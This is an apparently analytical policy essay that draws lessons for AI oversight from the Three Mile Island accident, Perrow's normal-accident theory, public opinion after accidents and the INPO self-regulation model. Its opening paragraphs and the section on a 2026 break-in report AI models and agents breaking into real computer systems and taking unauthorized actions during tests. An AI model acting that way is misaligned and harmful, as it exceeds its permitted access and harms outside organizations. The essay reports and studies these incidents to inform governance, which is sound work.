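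Even a company that is trying to find serious incidents can miss some. In July Anthropic reported that it had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and had found three cases of a model breaking into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff who were preparing files for outside review by METR then found records that the search had missed. Those records contained a fourth case, dating from January, about seven months earlier. Anthropic widened the search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

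All four cases arose from tests, built by an evaluation partner, in which the model was told it had no internet access when it did. The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem, though it had connected its test to the internet on purpose. In nine of its 43 test runs, another Anthropic model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report in August and no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

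By early August, Anthropic had public warnings from its own tests and the institute's that agents could do harm in tests connected to the internet. It stopped the process that had sent the false tip only after finding the tip, and then suspended internet access in all its internal testing. The sequence resembles the FAA's failure to act on what TWA and the Air Force had told it, although the tests differed and the connection is easier to see in hindsight. After a warning, the FAA can order every operator to make the same repair, but no American agency has an equivalent power to order every AI developer to change how it tests its agents.

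Sharing details is also riskier in AI than in aviation. A report about a badly drawn chart helps pilots and is of little use to others, but a report about how an agent broke into a website could help future attackers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the affected organizations' names and some details, partly for this reason and partly because the organizations asked. Developers could share more through a confidential channel than in a public report, if they trusted whoever ran it with their secrets.

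Pilots are on board, so their own safety gives them a reason to report hazards, and no law can give AI developers that reason. A pilot who keeps quiet about a dangerous approach may have to fly it again next week, while an engineer who keeps quiet about a badly behaved agent will usually be in no danger from it and may be helping the company release its next model on time. Mechanics filed few reports in 1996, which fits this explanation, though they may simply have been less familiar with the reporting system. An AI scheme would therefore need to rely less on voluntary reports and more on automatic monitoring and on outsiders with a legal right to see the records.

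## The Three Mile Island accident and the explanations of its cause

Automatic monitoring helps only if people can interpret the readings. Early on March 28, 1979, more than 100 alarms went off at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but the operators did not realize that the reactor was losing cooling water. They reduced the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the accident was the most serious in the history of American commercial nuclear power, although little radiation escaped. Scholars still disagree about whether good management could have prevented it.

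### How the cooling worked

The accident happened in the plant's second reactor, Unit 2. In its core, the splitting of uranium atoms heated metal-clad fuel rods, and pumps drove water past the rods in a closed loop to carry the heat away. Pressure about 150 times that of the atmosphere kept this water from boiling. The hot water then ran through tubes in two steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water, the feedwater, into steam that drove a turbine. If the feedwater stopped, the water in the closed loop could no longer give up its heat in the normal way.

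A tank called the pressurizer controlled the pressure in the reactor's loop. It held water with steam above it, and a relief valve at the top could let steam out if the pressure rose too high. No instrument measured the water level around the core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators instead judged how much water the reactor had by the level in the pressurizer, and if the pressurizer had plenty, they assumed that the core did too.

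A nuclear reactor needs water to cool it even after it is shut down. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of what the reactor produced while running. If too much of the water boils away, the metal cladding of the fuel rods reacts with steam and gives off hydrogen. At higher temperatures, the fuel itself melts. Two further barriers should then hold the radioactive material: the steel vessel and its pipes, and a containment building with concrete walls four feet thick.

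### From the first pump failure to the melted core

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, reconstructed the accident almost second by second. It began just after 4:00 a.m., when the feedwater pumps stopped, probably because water had leaked into compressed-air lines that controlled some valves, as it had at least twice before. Pressure in the reactor's loop rose and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the first pump failed, the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Up to this point, the reactor had responded as designed.

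The relief valve should have closed five seconds later. It stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for the next two hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the electrical command to close, but the operators thought it showed that the valve had closed. The plant had added this light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The water level in the pressurizer kept rising. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without the steam cushion they would have trouble controlling the pressure and might damage the system. One of them therefore shut off one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. But the loop was leaking. As its pressure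 fell, water in the core began to boil, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer, so the level there kept rising even though the reactor was losing water.

Other signs pointed to the open valve, but each had another plausible explanation. The pipe below it reached 285°F. The operators were used to high readings there because a valve had been leaking for weeks, although the plant's procedures told them to close a backup valve once the pipe passed 130°F. Someone had also left valves closed on the emergency feedwater lines, and a maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown this. The operators found the mistake after eight minutes. It had little effect on the reactor, but it took up their time and added to the confusion. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind, and one operator later testified that he "would have liked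 to have thrown away the alarm panel".

Around 5:00 a.m. the main pumps began to shake because they were moving steam as well as water. By 5:41 the operators had switched them all off to protect them, so water stopped circulating through the core. At 6:22 somebody closed the backup valve, which stopped the leak. Witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was. The operators did not restore a strong flow of emergency water for almost another hour, and then kept it up for only 18 minutes. They probably did not cover the core again until about 10:30. That afternoon hydrogen burned inside the containment building, which withstood the jump in pressure.

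The commission could not see inside the reactor and thought that at most a few tons of the fuel had melted, and possibly none. When workers opened the vessel in the 1980s, they found that about half the core had melted and that some 20 tons had flowed to the bottom of the steel vessel without breaking through it. If the operators had left the emergency pumps running, the core would not have been damaged, even with the relief valve open.

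### Radiation and health

Between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while about 7.5 million curies stayed in the reactor's water loop. The two million people living within 50 miles received an average dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The President's Commission put the highest dose to any member of the public at 70 millirems, less than a year of natural radiation in the area. Three workers received 3,000 to 4,000 millirems, above the three-month legal limit of 3,000.

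Nobody knows exactly how harmful such small doses are, so scientists extrapolate from the effects of larger ones. One projection put the expected number of extra cancer deaths at 0.7, which implies about a 50% chance (*e*^(−0.7)) of no deaths, a 35% chance of one, and a 12% chance of two. About 325,000 of the people living nearby would eventually die of cancer from other causes, so no statistical study could detect such a small increase.

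Later research mostly agrees. The NRC cites investigations by Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh that found negligible effects on physical health, and *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the industry group NEI, counts more than a dozen epidemiological studies. But in 1997 the epidemiologist Steve Wing and colleagues reanalyzed the Columbia data and argued that cancer had risen where the radioactive plume had passed, which would require much larger releases than the official estimates. Most researchers have not accepted their argument.

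The commission found that the main harm to health was severe but short-lived mental stress, which was worst among people who lived within five miles or had preschool children. NRC officials added to the stress. Some recommended an evacuation after misunderstanding a radiation release, and others wrongly feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor would explode.

### The two inquiries

Other investigators had already blamed operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a major accident, but it asked why trained people had acted that way. The operators had scored above the national average on the NRC's licensing tests, and their training met the agency's standards, but those standards required little understanding of how a reactor behaves in an accident. The simulator they trained on could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level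 together with falling pressure. In the control room, some important indicators were on the back of the panel. The firm that designed the plant had recognized that too many alarms were dangerous but never solved the problem.

The commission traced much of this to the regulator's focus on what it considered the worst accident, the sudden break of a huge pipe. Such a break leaves no time for people to act, so machines must respond automatically. NRC officials assumed that a plant able to survive a large break could survive a small one. But a small leak develops slowly enough for operators to intervene, and they may do the wrong thing. One NRC director testified that the agency had thought of the operator as "a force for good" who could only help.

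The NRC had evidence against that assumption. A 1974 study for its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, showed that small leaks were much more likely than large ones and could do as much damage. By the study's figures, an accident like the one at Three Mile Island should have been expected within the roughly 400 reactor-years that the country's reactors had already accumulated. The NRC did not use the study systematically in its design reviews.

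The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reserved its strictest requirements for parts classed as "safety-related". The relief valve and the backup valve behind it were both exempt, each because the other was there. Boeing later used similar reasoning to avoid adding a second sensor for MCAS on the 737 MAX, treating the pilots as the backup.

Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, thought his colleagues went too far in criticizing the whole industry after studying one plant. He argued that the NRC's analysis of failures was more demanding than they implied, but that it ignored how operators could defeat a safety system. He also pointed out that the equipment had performed better than expected, and the full commission largely agreed. Decades of regulating equipment had produced a plant that could contain a partial meltdown, but the regulation of training and procedures had been superficial.

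The NRC commissioned its own inquiry from the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, who published *Three Mile Island: A Report to the Commissioners and to the Public* with George Frampton in 1980. They too concluded that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management. They also calculated that a large part of the fuel would have melted if the backup valve had stayed open for another 30 to 60 minutes, but the cleanup later showed that a large part had melted anyway.

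### The warning from Davis-Besse

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also saw the pressurizer level rise and cut back the emergency cooling. They were lucky, because the reactor was running at 9% of full power and they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes.

A Babcock & Wilcox engineer investigated and saw how dangerous the operators' mistake could have been. His superior wrote a memo 13 months before Three Mile Island, urging the company to give its customers clear instructions. According to Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the memo went to the customer service division, which dealt with interruptions to a plant's operation and was mainly concerned about pressurizers filling up. After months without an answer, an engineer met the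 responsible manager at a water cooler and asked about the memo. The manager said something to the effect that there was no problem, but the engineer wasn't sure which problem he meant.

Several people outside the company had also noticed the problem. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, described almost exactly what would happen at Three Mile Island, and Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply to him. In January 1978, an NRC official warned of the likely mistake. An NRC inspector spent five months trying to interest his superiors in what the Davis-Besse operators had done, then went directly to two of the agency's commissioners, whom he met a week before the accident. The NRC published a description of the Davis-Besse event, but filed it under "valve malfunction" and did not mention that the operators had interrupted the cooling.

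In the case of TWA flight 514, one airline's warning never reached another, but before the Three Mile Island accident both the manufacturer and the regulator had the warning in writing. A better system for collecting reports would therefore not have been enough. Someone also had to be responsible for deciding what each report required and making sure it was done.

### What the government adopted

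The President's Commission called for fundamental changes in the NRC and the industry, above all in attitudes. It rejected a moratorium on new reactors by eight votes to four. The government accepted many of its practical recommendations but kept the NRC's structure.

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Replace the NRC's five commissioners with one administrator | Congress kept the five but let President Carter strengthen the chairman in 1980 |
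| Create a standing committee to oversee reactor safety | Carter appointed a temporary one |
| Require an approved emergency plan before licensing a plant | The NRC did so in 1980 |
| Set up government-accredited schools for operators | The industry's new institute, INPO, came to accredit the utilities' own training |
| Train operators on realistic simulators | The NRC later required simulators that matched each plant |
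| Keep regional stocks of potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid | The NRC left this to the states, and began offering them free supplies in 2001 |

The NRC also placed at least two resident inspectors at every plant and opened a center to receive emergency reports around the clock. In 1985 GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Should Report on Progress in Implementing Lessons Learned* that utilities had completed 84% of the tasks in the agency's action plan at the 51 plants it checked. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of letting serious safety problems fester for years. The two findings are compatible, since a count of completed tasks doesn't measure how much each one mattered. The commission had warned that technical fixes would achieve little if the same organizations carried them out with the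 same attitudes.

### Perrow's normal accident

The commission also asked Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, for help. He had never thought about industrial accidents before, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, but that work led him to argue that serious accidents are unavoidable in some systems, however careful everyone is. He called them "normal accidents" because they follow from the nature of the system, though they may be rare.

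Such a system has two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see. At Three Mile Island, for example, a leak at the top of the pressurizer made the pressurizer look full. The second is tight coupling, which means that each step follows quickly from the last and leaves little time to think. Complexity makes a combination of small failures incomprehensible at first, and tight coupling lets the failures spread before anyone understands them. In *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984), Perrow adds that the two properties make conflicting demands on an organization, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgment, while tight coupling requires strict central control.

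Perrow's argument leads him to agree with the manager who left the Davis-Besse memo unanswered. The commission called this a failure of communication, but the manager insisted that the memo had simply been a low priority. Utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of significant events a year. No one knows which report mattered until after an accident, and an operator could not have remembered them all. Passing on every warning would have overwhelmed the industry. Perrow observes that owners prefer to describe an accident as the failure of one part because they can then fix the part and keep the system.

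### Was it preventable?

In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident. He attributes it to management failures, especially failures to pass on information, which also explain many other disasters. Perrow's theory seems to fit few accidents, so losing its leading example would seriously weaken it. Hopkins sympathizes with Perrow's wish to stop people blaming the operators, but points out that a management explanation does this equally well.

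The evidence favors Hopkins on this accident. The operators were baffled, but engineers at two organizations had understood the same combination of failures more than a year before. The instruction they wanted to send out was short, and Babcock & Wilcox sent it to its customers soon after the accident. This warning did not depend on one memo, although Perrow makes a good point about the flood of warnings. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the 1974 study had already shown that small leaks deserved priority. The commission considered an accident like this "eventually inevitable" given bad training, procedures and control rooms, whereas Perrow thinks such accidents would happen even in the best plants.

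Evidence that one accident was preventable leaves open whether all such accidents are. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, took up that question by studying organizations that did dangerous, complex work with few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. In these high-reliability organizations, leaders put safety first, staff trained constantly and studied small errors, and important jobs had backups. Authority also moved to whoever was best placed to act, so even a junior sailor on a carrier could stop a landing. These organizations partially answered Perrow's dilemma by using strict procedures in normal times and local judgment in emergencies. Some safety engineers are also more confident than Perrow that people can manage the risk. *High reliability organizations* (2019)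 contrasts him with one of them, Nancy Leveson, who studies the same kind of system accident.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The military had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, so its record should have fit the Berkeley theory. Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm meant to protect the weapons. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed aircraft and nearly took off, believing that war had begun. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. He added that organizations often fail to learn from near misses because the people involved want to avoid blame.

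However, no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, which the Berkeley researchers could count as a success. Perrow's theory is hard to refute because it predicts only that an accident will happen eventually. The later record of American reactors is similarly ambiguous. The country had about 480 reactor-years of experience by the time of Three Mile Island and has had well over 4,000 since. At one meltdown per 480 reactor-years, it would have had eight or more since then, but it has had none. That suggests that better management helped, but a single accident is a poor basis for estimating the original rate, and reactors at Chernobyl and Fukushima did melt down.

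### Normal accidents in AI

Scholars applied Perrow's theory to AI policy before today's language models existed. In *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued that even AI programs with a narrow purpose were prone to the kind of accident Perrow described. People connected these programs to one another, could not see how they worked and used them under competitive pressure, so an error could spread before anyone noticed it. Maas thought large cascading errors were inevitable but that careful deployment could make them less harmful.

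Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, drew on the Berkeley research in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). He argued that in high-risk uses, an AI system and the people around it must together work as a high-reliability organization. Robert Williams and Roman Yampolskiy combined both theories in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a guide to judging the risks of a particular use of AI from the properties of the wider system.

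Perrow's description fits some uses of AI better than others. A chatbot is loosely coupled, because its wrong answers usually do nothing until a person acts on them. Agents that run commands themselves are more tightly coupled. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also showed interactive complexity, because they communicated in a way OpenAI had not planned.

Hopkins's argument may be weaker for AI than for Three Mile Island. It works there because engineers understood reactors well enough to describe the accident in advance, and managers only had to listen to them. Nobody understands a frontier model that well. There may be no equivalent of the Davis-Besse memo for some AI failures, because no one inside the company will have foreseen them. Other failures will be ordinary, such as someone connecting a test to the internet by mistake, and better management could prevent many of those.

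The two theories recommend different policies. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because he thought their worst accidents were both unavoidable and intolerable. He would have kept airliners and tried to improve them. Applied to AI, his approach would rule out some uses, perhaps including agents that control weapons or power grids. The Berkeley approach would allow those uses if the organizations responsible were better run, which is closer to what David Robinson wanted from OpenAI. Developers could also loosen the coupling, for instance by requiring a person's approval before an agent does anything irreversible. That would make agents slower and less useful, and a company under competitive pressure would be tempted to remove the delay.

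## Public reaction to Three Mile Island and the idea of an AI warning shot

A company that slows its AI agents down for safety falls less far behind its rivals if a law makes them do the same. Some people who want such a law doubt that Congress will pass one before a warning shot, meaning a visible accident short of catastrophe, because they think abstract arguments about dangerous AI rarely persuade voters or politicians. The Three Mile Island accident seems to support their view. It did little or no physical harm to the public, but it alarmed the country and led to a presidential commission and new rules.

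Their argument draws seven lessons from 1979:

- An accident can change public opinion within weeks.
- The strength of the reaction depends only loosely on how much harm the accident did.
- Films and news coverage affect how people react.
- People react more strongly if they already distrust those in charge.
- People can fear a technology without understanding it, and confusion may add to the fear.
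- Campaigners achieve more after an accident if they have allies in larger movements.
- The laws that follow may do little for safety, though the industry may reform itself more effectively.

People who make this argument admit that it rests on one case. They also concede that a meltdown is easier to picture than an AI system with its own aims, that American politics has become more partisan since 1979, and that AI companies may be better able to resist legislation than the nuclear industry was.

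### How far opinion moved

The usual evidence for the first lesson is that support for building more reactors fell from about 60% to about 45%. That somewhat overstates the change. Rankin, Melber and colleagues (1981), in *Nuclear Power and the Public*, reviewed about 230 surveys, including two national series that had asked about new reactors for years. Their averages are:

| Building more reactors | Before the accident | After it, to 1981 |
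|---|---|---|
| Harris: in favor | 57% | 49% |
| Harris: opposed | 26% | 42% |
| Harris: unsure | 17% | 9% |
| Cambridge: in favor | 51% | 45% |
| Cambridge: opposed | 30% | 40% |
| Cambridge: unsure | 19% | 16% |

Soon after the accident, support for new reactors fell to 44% in one Harris poll in April and to 39% in Cambridge's June poll. Opposition rose more than support fell, apparently because many undecided people decided against them. Women's views changed much more than men's. By 1981, men had almost returned to their earlier position, but women had not.

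Support in the Harris poll recovered quickly after the accident, reaching 56% by August 1979, one point lower than a year before. It dropped to 42% in November, just after the President's Commission published its report, and rose to 48% in December. The inquiry had put the accident back in the news, and that seems to have briefly moved opinion about as much as the accident itself did.

People's own accounts of how the accident affected them suggest a bigger change than the trend does. In a Cambridge poll described in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 42% said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and another 42% said it had made no difference. Some of those less inclined had presumably opposed nuclear power already. Beliefs about safety hardly changed. According to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile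 Island*, which reviewed more than forty polls, 64% of Americans called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe in October 1978, and 67% said so the week after the accident.

It is harder to say how much of the change was already under way. Resources describes opposition as rising before the accident, while Rankin and colleagues tested the Harris and Cambridge poll series for an earlier trend and found none. The Harris test was weak because the series had only six polls, in which opposition rose from 19% in 1975 to 31% in August 1978, with one odd result in between. The Cambridge series had 18 polls, and opposition stayed close to 30% in most of them. The accident therefore probably caused most of the 1979 shift in opinion on building reactors somewhere in the country.

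About half of the decline in people's willingness to live near a reactor came before the accident. The share who would accept a nuclear plant in their area fell from 57% in 1971 to 43% in August 1978, and then to 28% in June 1980.

The accident's long-term effect is also unclear. In June 1981 the Cambridge poll still found 44% for new reactors and 42% against. By 1984 nearly two-thirds of Americans were opposed. The sociologist Eugene Rosa, in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, writes that the public was ambivalent after Three Mile Island and turned firmly against nuclear power after the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports him as saying that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, that much of the change coincided with the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. The second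 account fits the 1984 figure better, since most Americans were already opposed two years before Chernobyl. If it is right, the public turned decisively against reactors some years after Three Mile Island, and partly for other reasons.

### Why this accident and not an earlier one

Several earlier accidents at American reactors had attracted little public attention. Reason's *We Need More Three Mile Islands* mentions one of them, a 1961 explosion that killed three workers. If the number of deaths determined how strongly the public reacted, that explosion would have caused more alarm than Three Mile Island.

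President Carter's energy plans had already put nuclear power in the news when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to hide it, had opened twelve days earlier, and *Newsweek* illustrated its coverage of the accident with images from the film. The accident took up 40% of the television networks' evening coverage in the first week, partly because there was little other news.

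The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, made matters worse when one of its spokesmen said there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown". Soon afterwards, the NRC said that a meltdown was possible. Many Americans had distrusted the industry before the accident, and in repeated polls afterwards a majority accused the company of concealing the danger. The NRC did better, with 44% approving of its performance and 41% disapproving.

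The accident also lasted long enough for the public to follow it as it happened. An explosion is usually over before reporters arrive, but officials at Three Mile Island spent days worrying publicly about a hydrogen bubble that turned out to be harmless. Two million people also lived within 50 miles of the plant, whereas very few Americans lived near a commercial reactor in 1961.

People abroad reacted differently to the same news. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* compares polls from before and after the accident in five other countries. Opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden and barely changed in Japan and West Germany. In France it fell, if anything, even though 97% of the French had heard of the accident and 76% thought it serious or catastrophic.

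Political organization may have mattered more than these swings in opinion. American opponents of reactors had allied with the environmental movement and campaigners against nuclear weapons. West German opinion hardly moved in 1979, but the antinuclear movement there later gained an ally in the new Green Party, and Germany eventually closed its reactors. The French movement had no comparable ally and failed to stop the construction of new reactors.

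All these explanations are plausible, but they were made in hindsight, about an accident already known to have provoked a strong public reaction. Someone who also counted the accidents the public ignored would be less confident that the next accident will lead to regulation. The explanations also give advocates little help in predicting which AI accident would matter, since nobody can control whether it happens in a quiet news week or coincides with a relevant film.

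### What the reaction achieved

Most Americans preferred making reactors safer to getting rid of them. Resources found that 67% to 75% would approve a pause in construction until safety questions were answered, while only 15% to 20% wanted to shut down every plant and build no more. When asked about licensing new reactors under better safety standards, only about a quarter were opposed. Voters made similar choices in 1980. Maine rejected a proposal to close its one reactor, and Missouri and South Dakota rejected other severe restrictions. Oregon voted to halt new plants until the federal government had somewhere to store the waste, and to require voter approval for each new plant after that.

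Of the seven lessons, the one about ineffective laws deserves the most attention from anyone hoping for a warning shot. Congress did little after the accident beyond modest changes to the NRC. One criticism of the NRC's part in the reforms seems too harsh, because its resident inspectors and rule on simulators addressed real weaknesses. That criticism is that the agency kept missing inspections and lacked the technical knowledge to see what plants needed to change, while the industry's own efforts did more good. But the criticism of Congress holds up, and Congress was the body that had felt the public pressure.

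The NRC could make these changes because it already had engineers, inspectors and the power to withhold a licence. It needed no new statute to tell a utility to retrain its operators. No American agency has such power over AI developers. After an AI accident, Congress would have to create the authority and find the experts while the public was demanding action, and it might well write a poor law. The 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon is a better precedent for creating an agency. Congress took two years to do so, and acted only after two more collisions.

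Advocates can work out their proposals in advance, so that lawmakers in a hurry have something sound to adopt. A vague demand for safety would leave the details to whoever had a draft ready, and the companies are likely to have one.

### The fear of an AI Chernobyl

People who worry about too much regulation make their own version of this argument. An article in Just Security (March 2025) warns that one large AI disaster, for example in cybersecurity or biotechnology, could become "AI's Chernobyl moment", after which the public would lose trust, lawmakers would pass burdensome rules, and the United States might fall behind China. It therefore recommends that the government act early but lightly by keeping its AI safety experts, testing the most advanced models, collecting incident reports in one place, and planning with companies for an emergency.

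An accident at one AI company could bring strict rules for all of them, so each has a selfish reason to care about its rivals' safety and to accept some regulation. But a careless company keeps all the benefit of moving fast and bears only part of the harm from a backlash. This makes voluntary promises unreliable and is an argument for rules that bind every company.

The article's history is shakier than its advice. It claims that Three Mile Island shattered Americans' optimism about nuclear power, but support in the Harris poll had nearly returned to its old level five months later. It also cites a statistical analysis that associates the accident with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide. It is hard to separate the accident's effect from everything else that was happening to the industry, and American utilities had begun ordering fewer reactors before 1979.

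*Reason*, a libertarian magazine, also argues that the reaction crippled nuclear power, but it blames "hyperbolic media meltdowns", antinuclear campaigners such as Jane Fonda, who had starred in *The China Syndrome*, and the red tape that followed. It points out that the accident caused no documented deaths or injuries and argues that reactors were very safe even before the new rules. It is arguing for more reactors to power AI and does not discuss how to regulate AI itself. If it is right, though, an AI warning shot could lead to expensive rules that prevent little harm.

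Part of that criticism is fair, since the public's fear was out of proportion to the radiation that escaped. But the accident did reveal real dangers, and even an exaggerated reaction can lead people to fix them. The operators' mistake might have ended worse at another plant, and the good safety record before 1979 was too short to show that serious accidents were rare.

### The July 2026 break-in as a test

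OpenAI called its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 a "warning shot". If a warning shot changes public opinion as Three Mile Island did, survey results from before and after July should differ.

The best available comparison shows no such change. Quinnipiac University has repeatedly asked Americans whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025). By March 2026 the figure was 55% (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026), a rise of 11 points in about a year without a famous accident. In September, two months after the break-in, it was 53%, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as little changed.

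A Reuters/Ipsos poll offers only weak evidence of a shift. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans in September thought AI was having a negative effect on society, the most since the question was first asked in March. But the figure for August was 36%, and the margin of error is three points, so the increase could be chance. Both readings also came after the break-in, so even a real rise between them might owe more to September's news, which included an Anthropic researcher resigning over the danger to humanity.

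Public opinion may have changed little because people were already worried about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and it was still 52% in June 2026, just before the break-in. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey also from before July, found that 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. In early 1979, by contrast, more Americans favored new reactors than opposed them, so an accident could change more people's minds.

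By the autumn of 2026, large majorities wanted stricter rules. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Without earlier readings, these figures can't show how the break-in affected public opinion. Even after it, 52% in the Quinnipiac poll worried more about people using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents, while 33% worried more about the agents.

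Politicians reacted more visibly. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July proposal that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The Department of Homeland Security would hold the shutdown power, according to *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* (Sweezy, 2026). The proposal is an example of a response that fits the drama of an accident better than its cause. A power to shut down a model is useful only once someone has noticed the trouble, and at first neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew about the attack.

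In September, senators of both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). This is some evidence against the worry that the response to a warning shot would split along party lines. A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on "rogue AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would let China take the lead, an objection that reactor regulators rarely faced in 1979.

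The courts offered a way to respond without a new statute. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group sought a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems, not money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious. California brought its own case in November. A court can order a company to change how it works, but a lawsuit deals with one company at a time and usually takes years.

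Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. AI was an issue in the campaign, but voters were also thinking about jobs and the data centers being built near their homes, so the result does not show how they judged the break-in. By early December Congress had still not passed a law on the safety of frontier models.

Five months is too short to judge the prediction. The break-in was also a mild test, since it injured nobody, forced no one to leave home and was hard to show on television. The break-in's clearest effect so far may have been on people inside the industry. Amodei cited it when he argued that companies should slow down, and he later asked for much stronger government powers than he had requested in June.

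The result still counts against the view that a warning shot would work mainly by changing the public's mind. Most Americans already wanted more regulation before July, and Congress had not acted. A future accident might matter more by making lawmakers treat AI as urgent, which opinion polls might not detect. Supporters of the prediction also need to say in advance how serious an accident must be and how long Congress has to respond. Otherwise they can dismiss any accident that brings no law as too small or too recent.

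## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and self-regulation by industry

American utilities responded to Three Mile Island faster than Congress did. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, they opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta, and its teams have inspected the country's nuclear power plants ever since. No law required this, and the utilities had already announced INPO when the President's Commission suggested in October that it might set standards of excellence for the industry. People who expect little from Congress on AI cite INPO as evidence that an industry can police itself.

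### Why each utility cared about the others' reactors

The political scientist Joseph Rees gave the best-known explanation in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). One company's accident at Three Mile Island had consequences for every company with a reactor. The NRC made other owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut them down for changes, and it stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. Executives concluded that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them. A well-run utility therefore had a financial reason to find the worst-run plants and make them improve, but it could not do this alone.

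Executives were still saying this three decades later. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told reporters in 2010 that the industry knew "we sink or swim together", according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*.

Jack Devanney, a reactor designer and a critic of nuclear regulation, puts more weight on insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large reactor must buy as much private liability insurance as the market offers, which is now $500 million. Since Congress amended the act in 1975, all reactor owners have had to share any damages above that amount, up to a fixed sum per reactor. Devanney argues that this made the utilities each other's insurers, and that they noticed only after Three Mile Island.

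This probably overstates what the act did in 1979. A utility could then owe at most $5 million per reactor for another company's accident, far less than a shutdown of every reactor would have cost it. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, well within the private coverage, so the other utilities paid nothing. Congress has since raised the limit to about $158 million per reactor, so pooled liability may better explain why INPO lasted than why utilities founded it. In 1980 utilities also set up a mutual insurer to cover the cost of replacement electricity after an accident, which gave them another stake in each other's plants.

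### How INPO works

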